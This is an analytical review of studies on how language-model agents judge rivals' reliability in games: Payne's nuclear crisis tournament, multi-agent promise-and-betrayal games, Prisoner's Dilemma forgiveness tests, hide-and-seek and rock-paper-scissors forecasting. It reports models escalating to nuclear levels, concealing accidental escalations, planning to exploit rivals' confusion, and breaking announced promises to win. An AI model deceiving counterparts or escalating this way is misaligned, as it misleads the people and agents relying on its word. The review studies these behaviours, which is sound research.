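Whenever a player chose nuclear signalling (125) or anything above it, the software had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing the action with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. The player learned that its action had been an accident, while its rival saw only the result. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

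No player told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, even though the prompt raised the possibility. Some planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now thought it was "more risk-prone than I actually am", and that it would use this. So Gemini expected its opponent to learn the wrong lesson from a broken signal.

Payne found that players read accidents as deliberate. After Claude had an accident, GPT-5.2 described Claude as consistently inclined to escalate and unreliable in its signals. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances.

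A player that treated every broken signal as deliberate could have been wrong quite often. Payne's match rates imply that an action went well beyond its signal about 105 times in the tournament. Each of the 46 accidents raised an action by at least 50 points, so accidents could account for as many as four in ten of those cases.

But suspicion was reasonable when a rival repeatedly broke its signals. In Payne's other example, Gemini complained after an accident that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in "four of the last five turns". Even with a 15% chance of an accident every turn, accidents would happen in four or more of five turns only about once in 450 times. Gemini was right to conclude that Claude was exceeding its signals on purpose, even if the latest case was an accident.

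The accidents also affect the claim about Claude's strategy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only make actions more severe, and that Payne includes them in his totals of each model's actions without saying so. He likewise reports GPT-5.2's action on turn 19 as 1000, though it chose 725. If he calculated the match rates in the same way, accidents would make every model look less reliable at nuclear levels but not at conventional ones. Payne attributes this same pattern in Claude's record to cunning. Accidents could explain a good part of it but probably not all, because Claude went well beyond its signals more often than GPT-5.2 did and sometimes explained why.

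### What a reanalysis could show

Payne has published his code and results, with 90 items of data for each turn, including the forecasts, the ratings and the history each player saw. Researchers could use the raw data for new analysis and to settle contradictions in the paper. For example, according to one footnote, Claude won a standoff game against GPT-5.2, but the results table shows that Claude lost it.

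The simplest test would compare the accuracy of every forecast with that of two rules that use the same five-turn panel, one repeating the rival's last action and the other averaging all five. If the models did no better than these rules, there would be little reason to think they had learned what their opponent was like. A learning curve could then show whether a player's forecasts improved after it had seen one, two or three broken signals. The curve should compare turns at similar levels of the escalation ladder, because errors measured in points tend to grow as a crisis escalates, which could make a model that was learning seem to be getting worse.

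To test whether Claude's signals became unreliable as the stakes rose, a researcher could group its turns by signal and by the state of the game beforehand, then check how often the action it chose, before any accident, matched the signal. This would give the probability that Claude would do what it signalled in a given situation, which is what a rival needed to know.

The software picked the accidents at random, which makes them an unusually good test of learning. Among turns with the same accident risk, only luck determined whether a rival saw a broken signal. If the rival's next forecast was higher after an accident than after a similar turn without one, the accident caused the difference. But the rival might be reacting to the more severe action rather than to the mismatch between signal and action. Comparing accidents with cases where a player announced an equally severe action and carried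 it out would help separate these explanations.

There were at most 46 such events, some on the last turn of a game, so only a large effect would show up clearly. The turns within a game also depend on one another, so 329 turns contain much less information than 329 separate trials. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline, but if two players were evenly matched, one or the other would win all three games a quarter of the time. According to the critique of Payne's methods, he reports no confidence intervals and did not test other wordings of the prompt. Wording can affect the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

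The goals a game sets may also matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players avoided war until the researchers gave one side an explicit objective. They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause, but they estimate a few hundred runs with a single model could test it.

*Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* estimates that the whole tournament cost less than $30 in model fees. At those prices, a researcher could run it a hundred times for a few thousand dollars, showing players the rival's current signal in some games and removing the record of past signals from others. If the players forecast just as accurately without the record, they were not learning from it.

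## Do models stop believing promises that are repeatedly broken?

In Shi and colleagues' *When Agents Lie*, every agent read all the announcements before choosing an action, whereas it is unclear whether players in Payne's crisis simulation saw their rival's signal before acting. Shi and colleagues ran six games with GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, some in groups of one model and some in mixed groups, with 20 trials of ten rounds for each combination. The agents' trust scores can be compared with their actions to see how they acted on what they thought of each other's promises.

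On the whole, the models were quick to mark down agents that broke their promises. They were much less consistent in using that judgement.

### The diner who kept paying

In the Diner's Dilemma, the five agents split a restaurant bill, and each always gains by ordering the expensive dish. A diner who orders cheap while everyone else orders expensive does very badly:

| Orders at the table | Each cheap diner earns | Each expensive diner earns |
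|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.00 | – |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| All expensive | – | 2.00 |

A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82, while each of them earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues report that these gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds.

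The payoffs also show what the agents ordered. If the Claudes always chose the expensive dish, Llama's average of 0.02 means it ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds. The Claudes should then have earned about 2.62 each, and they did.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to a clash over what announcements mean. In their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat it as cheap talk. Llama therefore orders cheap because the others have promised to, and ends up paying for their expensive dishes. If so, Llama should have trusted agents that lied to it. Their appendix on trust makes it possible to check:

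| Llama's four companions | Companions' false announcements | Llama's trust in them, rounds 1–5 | Llama's trust in them, rounds 6–10 | Llama's earnings | Each companion's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Llama announcing first | 79% | 1.21 | 1.77 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| GPT-5.2, Llama announcing last | 88% | 1.26 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Claude, Llama announcing first | 14% | 2.08 | 3.27 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
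| Claude, Llama announcing last | 26% | 1.86 | 3.24 | −0.10 | 2.67 |

The Claude agents, which gained most from Llama, rarely lied to it. They mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered it, so Llama was right to trust their announcements more as the game went on. The published rates imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in nearly half the cases where a Claude agent had announced the expensive one, so it was not relying on a false promise in those cases.

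The explanation fits the GPT-5.2 tables better. Those agents usually promised to order cheap and didn't. The same arithmetic suggests that Llama ordered cheap only when those agents had promised to, and that it did so after about four in ten of their promises. But Llama gave the same agents trust scores close to the bottom of the scale.

Llama's scores were low from the start with GPT-5.2 and rose with Claude, so they did not fall while its orders stayed the same. In both cases the scores were roughly right about the announcements. Llama's losses therefore look more like a failure to act on those scores than a failure to learn.

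The experiment's design may explain some of this. The prompt for the final choice included neither the trust notes nor past payoffs. An agent saw everyone's earnings just after a round, but only its notes carried over to the next one. Unless Llama had written its losses into those notes, it planned its next order without any record of them.

Llama's trust was less accurate in some other groups. When one GPT-5.2 agent joined four Llamas and announced last, about half of its announcements were false. The Llamas' trust in it still rose from 2.59 to 3.76, and it earned 6.31 a round, compared with 1.82 for the Llamas.

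### A game where disbelief pays

El Farol Bar, another of the six games, is a better test of whether agents act on distrust, because a diner does better with the expensive dish whatever they believe. In El Farol Bar, five agents each decide whether to go to a bar or stay at home. An agent that goes gets 10 if no more than two agents go, and −5 if three or more do. An agent that stays at home gets 0. An agent should go if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that at most one other agent will.

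Llama agents in this game broke about 99% of their announcements, saying they would go and then staying at home. An agent that believed the announcements of four Llamas would stay at home, but one that had learned to expect the opposite could go every time and earn 10.

A single Claude among four Llamas largely did this. It went in about 74% of rounds when it announced first and 86% when it announced last, earning 7.40 and 8.55 a round respectively. Its trust in the Llamas was already low in the first five rounds and fell to almost exactly 1 in the last five. Claude's tendency to go depended on what the others did, since groups of five Claudes averaged 0.71, whereas they would have earned −5 each if all five had gone.

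GPT-5.2 came to distrust the Llamas too. Its trust fell from 2.13 to 1.14 when it announced first, and from 1.78 to 1.03 when it announced last. But it went to the bar in only about 14% and 33% of rounds, respectively, and earned 1.30 and 3.30. An agent that lies about going stays at home, so GPT-5.2 either did not use the lies it had noticed to predict what the Llamas would do, or did not act on the prediction.

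This is the clearest evidence in the study that models differ in how well they use a record of broken signals. But Llama was unusually easy to exploit because its signals were false in the same way almost every time. An opponent that lied half the time would have been much harder to predict.

### When announcements became honest

In the Diner's Dilemma, mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 produced the opposite result to Llama's. Their announcements became truthful by the fourth round and their trust rose to match, but they all kept ordering the expensive dish, so neither model had an advantage.

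That description fits some of these groups better than others. When one GPT-5.2 agent played with four Claudes and announced first, 21% of GPT-5.2's announcements and 10% of the Claudes' were false over the ten rounds. With one Claude among four GPT-5.2 agents, the figures were 44% and 66%. Neither could have exceeded 30% if all lying had stopped by the fourth round. In groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2, at least 90% of announcements were false in every round. Those agents' trust in each other stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2, so they did stop believing each other's promises.

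The best evidence that trust and behaviour can change together comes from groups of Claudes playing Public Goods. Each of the five players has 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half before the players split it equally. Each token returns 0.30 to the player who gave it, so each player does best by giving nothing. But they each earn 7.50 if everyone gives everything, compared with 5.00 if everyone gives nothing.

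In the first round, every Claude's announcement was false and nobody contributed anything. Their trust in each other was 1.00, the lowest possible score. By the last round, only 8% of announcements were false, trust had reached 4.19 and average earnings had risen to 6.07. Those earnings imply an average contribution of about 2.1 tokens.

GPT-5.2's announcements in the same game became just as honest, as the share that were false fell from 97% to 5%. But its earnings ended at 5.03, so it was contributing almost nothing and announcing that it would. Llama did the reverse of Claude. It kept breaking close to 90% of its announcements, and its average contribution fell from about 2.0 tokens to 0.4. Distrust may have led the Llamas to give less, but they could also have noticed that giving less earned them more.

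### Where the gap disappears

Llama's disadvantage almost vanished in Weakest Link, a coordination game. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, then earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If four players choose 5, the fifth earns 5 by also choosing 5 and nothing by choosing 0. A player who promises effort and gives none therefore hurts itself as well as the others. Groups of Claudes never broke an announcement in this game and earned the maximum of 5.00 in every round.

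In mixed groups playing Weakest Link, the two models' payoffs were never more than 0.38 apart, but mixing could still hurt both models. In a group of two GPT-5.2 agents and three Claudes, GPT-5.2 earned 0.48 and the Claudes 0.62, so everyone lost about equally.

Shi and colleagues say that the gaps were also below 0.40 in El Farol Bar, but their payoff table shows a gap of 8.51 between Claude and the Llamas it outguessed. Calling that exploitation would be misleading, because the Llamas stayed at home and would have earned nothing anyway. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, every expensive dish adds to everyone's bill.

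Even there, the pattern is not completely stable. When two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the table lists payoffs of 4.38 a round for the Llamas and only 1.53 for GPT-5.2. To get those payoffs, GPT-5.2 would have had to order the cheap dish about 90% of the time and the Llamas only about a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with how GPT-5.2 played elsewhere.

### What ten rounds leave open

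Ten rounds can show that an error persists despite repeated losses, but not that it would last for fifty rounds. For the mixed groups, Shi and colleagues report earnings as averages over the whole game and trust as averages over each half, so a gap that was slowly closing could look the same as one that was not.

The prompts also gave the agents little reason to think about the future. They did not include the number of rounds or any mention that an agent's actions might affect its later earnings. An agent told to expect a hundred rounds might have taken more care of its reputation.

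Many of the worst liars lied from the first round, so the experiment shows how agents treat a stranger who turns out to be dishonest. It was not designed to test how they respond when an agent keeps its word for several rounds and then stops. The stakes also do not rise during a game, as they do at the reservoir when a neighbour has dry days. Researchers could test both by replacing one of the five agents with a program that made honest and false announcements on a fixed schedule.

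### Never forgiving one defection

Distrust can also go too far. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players earn 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing. GPT-4's opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every remaining round.

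The players made no announcements, so GPT-4 was responding to the other player's moves rather than to broken promises. The result hardly changed when the researchers tried different labels, cover stories, units of payment and longer games. GPT-4 kept defecting even when they told it that the other player would defect only once.

This raised GPT-4's own score. It earned 90 points against a program that would cooperate whatever GPT-4 did, and would have earned 72 by forgiving the program immediately. Constant defection is also the standard theoretical solution in a game with a known end. But GPT-4's defection does not seem to have come from this reasoning, since it started by cooperating. Its play also did not change in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

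GPT-4 would lose about 3 points a round through the same habit against an opponent that returned cooperation for cooperation. A warning that the other player sometimes made mistakes did change its behaviour. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report in their preprint that GPT-4 then began cooperating again in round 3.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had to answer with a single token in the experiment, without any written reasoning, so its result is weak evidence about current models. The Claude agents in Public Goods are a counterexample, since they went from complete distrust to keeping most of their promises within ten rounds.

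*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a more direct test. Two agents each chose a quantity in every round, and both had been keeping their quantities low. In round 6, the researchers made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, at the other's expense. The other agent retaliated with 5.0. In round 7, the researchers cut the offender's quantity to 2.5 as an apology, and the other agent returned to 3.75, the cooperative level.

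A sensible player might behave that way, but this is only one demonstration. The paper explains the behaviour with a formula in which trust drops from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1. The researchers calculated those values from the agent's choices, so they describe what it did, not what it believed.

### When players slip

Forgiveness matters more when players can defect by accident. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, reversed 10% of the actions in a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. At that rate, a partner who always means to cooperate has about a 65% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds. A player who never forgave a defection would soon stop cooperating for the rest of the game.

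They used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and told it that either player could occasionally take an unintended action. In some games the players could send each other a one-sentence message every round. Neutral agents, whose only instruction was to maximise their payoff, went back to cooperating after a mutual defection only 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. In one game without messages, two neutral agents kept retaliating, one defecting just as the other tried to cooperate, and by round 20 both had stopped trying to cooperate. In a game with messages, two neutral agents defected for two rounds, said that they hoped to cooperate again, and then did.

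The warning about mistakes made GPT-4 more forgiving, but this newer, much smaller model also needed a message from its partner.

The researchers also told some agents to mislead their opponents. These agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1%. In the two-player game, the misleading agents averaged 1.69 points a round against neutral opponents, less than the 2.33 each that two neutral agents averaged against each other. Their opponents responded to the lies by defecting too.

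That response does not show that Gemma learned how reliable its opponent's messages were. The prompt contained every past action but only the latest message, so an agent could not compare earlier promises with what followed. An agent that ignored messages and punished defections would have treated the liars much the same way.

Deception worked far better in a four-player game with a shared orchard. Each round, players chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up the waste that stopped apples growing. One deceptive agent played with three neutral ones. When players could send messages, the deceptive agent earned 7.87 a round and the neutral agents earned 1.21. Without messages, it earned 3.92 and they earned 2.03. In a large share of the rounds when it was harvesting, the deceptive agent told the others that it was cleaning, and they cleaned more often than they did without messages.

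Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that the honest players could not punish only the liar, because the apples would run out for everyone if they stopped cleaning. Some of the honest players' losses may therefore reflect a lack of good options rather than misplaced trust. But that does not explain why messages made them clean more. The liar's words seem to have influenced them even though its past actions were in the prompt.

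Apologies, like promises, should gradually lose credibility if an agent often makes them and then defects again. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines when language model agents apologise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether they then cooperate, and how their opponents respond. Its scenarios are separate rather than rounds of a continuing game, so the study cannot show whether an agent believes a fifth apology less than the first.

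### Giving agents a reputation record

Software can also keep track of some of an opponent's past behaviour for an agent. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a game in which agents competed for industry and military power while using up a shared natural resource. The agents could declare whom they planned to attack next, and could lie. In some versions, they also received information about how consistently their neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions.

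Agents lied even without explicit permission. Permission mainly led them to bluff more and mislead their neighbours about planned attacks, rather than to betray them directly more often. Agents used up less of the resource when they had the reputation record and information about how much of the resource was left.

This suggests that a ready-made record can help agents behave more cautiously, but resource use is only an indirect measure of whether they believed each other less. A better measure would be whether an agent prepared for an attack after a neighbour with a poor record said it would attack someone else.

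## Can models infer what an opponent will do from its past moves?

When both players are language models, as in the crisis simulation and the restaurant games, nobody knows what forecast a perfect observer would have made. If the opponent is a program instead, researchers know the exact probability of its next move, and sometimes also its prediction of its rival's move. The games below have no announcements, so past moves are the only evidence.

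Recent models do well against programs with fixed habits. They do much worse against programs that keep adjusting to them.

### Hide-and-seek against a program

In the benchmark that Xie and colleagues published in October 2026, two players simultaneously choose between the same two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider scores the opposite. A live match lasts 50 rounds, and a player who chooses at random averages zero.

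Some of the opponents follow simple rules. One picks a favourite place with a fixed probability. Another, called win-stay/lose-shift, repeats its choice after a win and changes it after a loss.

Three others take their names from theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. ToM0 estimates which place its rival tends to choose and plays against that tendency. ToM1 assumes its rival is a ToM0 player and infers what that rival has probably learned about ToM1's choices. ToM2 allows for either kind of rival, so it has to learn how sophisticated its rival is as well as what the rival currently expects, as *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* (2020) explains.

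If a hider has mostly gone left, a ToM0 seeker will look left. A ToM1 hider predicts this and goes right, and a ToM2 seeker that has identified the hider as ToM1 looks there too. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) used programs like these as opponents for people playing hide-and-seek.

After each round, these programs update a set of internal numbers (2 for ToM0, 13 for ToM1 and 37 for ToM2). The updates change their predictions, but their rules stay the same. Before every move, researchers can read the probability the program assigns to the rival's next choice and the probability that the program itself will choose a particular place.

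### Scoring a forecast

If the opponent will go left with probability 0.8 and a model forecasts 0.6, the error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. The mean squared error averages these squares over many forecasts, so lower is better. Squaring gives large errors disproportionately more weight than small ones.

Xie and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a constant guess of one half, which a player who had learned nothing might make. This guess is hard to beat when the true probabilities stay near one half, and a model that makes confident mistakes will do worse.

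### Using a belief and inferring one

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was much better at using an opponent's belief than at working it out. The researchers tested this on six recorded matches of ten rounds each, which gave 54 decisions after the opening rounds. GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when the prompt contained its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 52 times (96.3%) when the prompt contained the true belief. With the true belief, the mean squared error of its forecasts also fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

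The true belief makes this game easy because, in both roles, the best choice is the opposite of what the opponent expects. A hider that expects the seeker to look left will go right, so the seeker should look right. A seeker that expects the hider to go left will look left, so the hider should go right. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule could use the belief in this way, so the high score does not require elaborate reasoning about other minds.

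The model's own estimates were still more useful than beliefs taken from other matches. Compared with having the true beliefs, the model lost an average of 0.19 points per decision when it used its own estimates and 0.30 when it was given beliefs from other matches.

A larger test used 24 new matches to check whether GPT-5.4 forecasts better when it also writes down the opponent's belief. The mean squared error of its forecasts was 0.064 without the belief and 0.059 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The belief reports had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 of the constant guess.

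Taking square roots puts the opponents' true beliefs typically about 0.11 from one half, and GPT-5.4's reports typically about 0.16 from those true beliefs. The constant guess of one half scored well because the opponents rarely held strong beliefs, but it doesn't help a player decide which place to choose. A report with a larger error can still fall on the correct side of one half, so GPT-5.4's reports could still contain some information even though they scored worse than the constant guess.

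Given the opponent's exact update rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. But it could not tell from the history which kind of opponent it faced or what that opponent currently expected. This is hard because several combinations of rule and belief may fit the same history of nine or fewer rounds.

The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A predictor that the researchers had trained on similar matches had an error of only 0.019 when given the same moves. Its training gave it an advantage over GPT-5.4, because it had learned what sort of opponent to expect.

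Sobotka and colleagues found that the open models they studied made fairly accurate estimates of what an opponent would do but were worse at acting on them. They found that GPT-5.4 mini mostly closed this gap between estimating and acting in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three. For newer models in simple games, making the estimate may now be harder than acting on it.

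### What training changed

Xie and colleagues could not retrain GPT-5.4, but they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to forecast the opponent's next move. The training prompts included the opponent's type, settings and starting values, but not its current belief.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Told the opponent's type in the test? | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Yes | 0.081 | 0.28 |
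| After training | Yes | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| After training, new matches | No | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| After extra training with the type always given | No | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| After extra training with the type given half the time | No | 0.034 | 0.18 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. For comparison, a constant guess had a mean squared error of 0.059 on the matches in the first two rows.

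Training turned a forecaster that was worse than a constant guess into a very good one, but most of the gain disappeared when the prompt no longer identified the opponent. Extra training without that information left the error 32% lower than the same amount of extra training with the opponent's type always given, which is a reduction of about 17% in the typical error.

Forecasts of ToM1 and ToM2 improved, but forecasts of ToM0, the simplest of the three, got worse. The model's forecasts of ToM2 did not clearly beat a constant guess. These results come from a single training run, so another run could produce a different pattern.

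Another kind of fine-tuning taught the same model which action to choose. Before this training, it averaged −13.5 against ToM2 when seeking and −14.4 when hiding. Afterwards, it averaged +2.3 and −1.2. Flipping a coin would have scored about zero, so these gains don't necessarily mean the model learned to predict its opponent's moves. The training may mainly have removed a pattern in the model's own play that ToM2 had been exploiting.

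Sound reasoning from one step to the next also did not guarantee a good forecast. In one run of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for desired outputs, Qwen2.5-7B learned to state a forecast, a best action and a final choice that agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were still worse than a constant guess.

### An easy win that needs no opponent model

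The scores from live play show a large difference between win-stay/lose-shift and ToM2:

| Model | Role | Average score against win-stay/lose-shift | Average score against ToM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | Hider | +43.9 | −1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | Hider | +33.9 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | Seeker | +38.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | Hider | +33.4 | +0.5 |

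Beating the win-stay/lose-shift program doesn't show that these models recognised its rule, because a player can win every round after the first by alternating between left and right. Suppose the seeker looks left. If the hider is there, it has lost and moves right. If the hider is on the right, it has won and stays there. In both cases, the seeker should look right next. The same reasoning applies to a hider facing a win-stay/lose-shift seeker.

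In one set of 20 matches against this program, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 every time, from 49 wins and one loss. It would get that score by losing the opening round and then alternating. The model may have learned the opponent's habit, but it would score the same if it had a habit of its own that happened to suit the game.

### Rock-paper-scissors in 2023 and 2026

Rock-paper-scissors has no equally simple trick that beats every fixed pattern, and models used to be poor at it. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), Fan, Chen and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten rounds against simple programs. GPT-3 did little better than chance even against a program that never changed its move. GPT-4 beat that program consistently after about three rounds and improved against programs that cycled through their moves. It had only a slight advantage against a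 program that copied GPT-4's previous move. All three models did about as well as chance against a program that chose the same move 70% of the time.

In 2023, Fan and colleagues also tested whether telling a model what its opponent would do improved its choices, using a different game where one of the opponent's two actions was always better for the opponent. GPT-4 predicted the opponent's action almost perfectly but chose the best reply only 60% to 75% of the time. It always chose the best reply when the prompt stated the opponent's action, so supplying this information helped even though GPT-4 could already predict it.

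By late 2025, models were much better at finding patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (February 2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. They compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same programs in an earlier experiment.

Seven of the programs had fixed habits, which they followed 90% of the time. The easiest program's habit was to move one step each round through the cycle from rock to paper to scissors. For the hardest, the next step depended on the result of the last round and the step it had taken before that.

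Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won more often against these seven programs than people did. The models found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. The models' advantage was especially clear against two of the harder programs, where people did little better than chance. Neither people nor models could exploit the hardest program. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it handled the growing history of moves badly.

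The models' prompt listed every previous round, whereas people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones. Some of the models' advantage could therefore come from having a complete written record.

### Fitting a program to a player

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues looked for short programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to raise its score. The search started with a program that gave each move the same probability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then proposed changes. The software adjusted the numbers in each new program to fit some of the games and tested the program's predictions on others.

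The search rewarded programs for both accuracy and simplicity. For each player, the researchers then chose the simplest program whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best.

All the chosen programs contained a table for predicting the opponent, but the tables differed in size:

| Player | Size of table | What the table tracks |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
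| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 3 × 3 = 9 | Which move tends to follow each of the opponent's moves |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | Which move tends to follow each pair of the opponent's moves |

Suppose an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. A table with three entries, one per move, shows only that it plays each move a third of the time, so a player can't use it to predict the next move. If the table instead has nine entries, one for each pair of consecutive moves, it shows that paper follows rock, and a player who has just seen rock should choose scissors. Wang and colleagues suggest that these larger tables explain why the stronger models won more often than people did.

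A program can predict a player's moves without working as the player does, and the researchers present their programs as hypotheses about how the players choose. One reason for caution is that a different part of the program could do the same job. Every player's program except GPT OSS 120B's also had a second table, which tracked how well each of the player's own moves had scored after every combination of previous moves. That table could record that scissors scores well after the opponent plays rock, without predicting that the opponent will play paper next. This may be how a program with only three entries for the opponent can describe people who beat a computer opponent that cycles through its moves.

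The fit was also far from perfect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chosen program typically gave a probability of about 0.49 to the move the model made, compared with 0.33 for random guessing, which leaves a lot of room for other explanations. The programs chosen for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 also predicted each other's models nearly as well as their own, so the difference between 9 and 27 entries may not mean much.

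Pooling the human players' data could have made people look simpler than they are. The human program describes the average of hundreds of players, some of whom may have tracked patterns that others missed, whereas each model's program is based on repeated games by a single model.

The evidence that the players tracked their opponents in some way is stronger than the evidence for the exact sizes of the tables. Most of the programs that fit well, both for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, included an opponent model. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those programs, and it may have tended to propose ideas already familiar from the academic literature on games.

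### Habits and changing beliefs

The other eight programs in the rock-paper-scissors study looked for patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. All the players won less often against these programs than against the ones with fixed habits. In principle these eight should have been easier to beat, because they never deviated from their rule and the others sometimes did. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 did only slightly better than random play against the hardest two, while people and GPT OSS 120B did worse than random.

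This is the clearest evidence that adaptation causes the difficulty, because the models, the game and the number of rounds were the same. A player can beat a program with a fixed habit by counting which moves usually come next, but to beat one that adapts, it also has to track what the program has learned from the player's own moves, which changes with each new move.

Even a fixed pattern becomes harder to learn when it depends on circumstances. Sobotka and colleagues told open models that their opponent was one of two types, each with its own fixed probabilities of choosing between two options. A simple probe of the larger models' internal activity could identify the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in "blue" and "red" rounds, the probe's accuracy fell below 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A faces the same problem at the reservoir, where it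 has to learn that B keeps its word on wet days but not on dry ones.

Models can also misread an opponent's habit before they recognise it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model that first concluded that its opponent cooperated in almost all rounds, then reread the history several times and corrected this to every round.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides important evidence on the other side. It tested GPT-5 in 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors against level-0, level-1 and level-2 programs. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its score rose by about 0.06 points a round with each level. People did slightly worse as the level rose, and a DeepSeek model did much worse.

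GPT-5 could cope with opponents that reason about their rivals, but these opponents may have been easier to predict than they sound. As the researchers describe it, a level-0 player tends to repeat its own frequent moves. A level-2 program that has mostly played rock expects its rival to predict more rock and play paper, and therefore plays scissors. Its choice depends on its own past moves, so a rival can learn, without considering what the program believes, that scissors tends to follow a run of rock.

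Sohail and colleagues also fitted a model of belief updating to the players' choices. By that measure, GPT-5 identified the program's level more accurately than people did, especially at level 2. But the fitted model inferred these beliefs from choices rather than from anything GPT-5 reported, and it found no dominant belief in nearly half of the rounds. GPT-5 also saw a written list of the last ten rounds, while people saw no list and had three seconds to choose.

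In the same study, asking the models to predict their opponent's move raised their scores even when they predicted poorly. The models played an employee who should work if the employer inspects and shirk if it does not. DeepSeek's model normally shirked in almost every round and earned 18.0 cents a round. When asked to predict the employer's choice first, it worked about 40% of the time and earned 25.1 cents, although its predictions were no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more, with predictions that were worse than chance. The employer was a program that learned from the models' choices, so both results suggest that the models gained by becoming less predictable.

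If software can estimate an opponent's type reliably, it can supply the part that GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with. *SAGE* (2026) keeps two such estimates, one based on the whole history and one on recent games, and puts both in the prompt so that the model can detect whether the opponent is changing. At the reservoir, a running count would be enough to show that B breaks its word on dry days. If B began varying its pumping in response to what A had learned, the old count would mislead A, and A would also have to estimate what B now expected A to do.

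## How many steps ahead do models reason about an opponent?

An opponent that tries to predict A's moves is hard to predict unless A knows roughly how far its reasoning goes. Economists often describe this with the level-k model. A level-0 player does not reason about the others at all. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and best-responds to that, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If *a*(*k*) is the action of a level-*k* player, then:

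*a*(*k*) = best response to *a*(*k* − 1)

A player's strategic depth is the number of these steps that its choice reflects.

The usual illustration is the game "guess two-thirds of the average". Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. Level-0 players guess at random, so they average 50, and a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*.

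| Level | Expects the others to average | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

A player who reasons through unlimited steps guesses 0, but 0 wins only if the others also guess very low. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses in the original laboratory experiment clustered near 37. Two-thirds of 37 is 24.7, so a level-2 player would have come closest, and a level-3 player would have been further off than a level-1 player.

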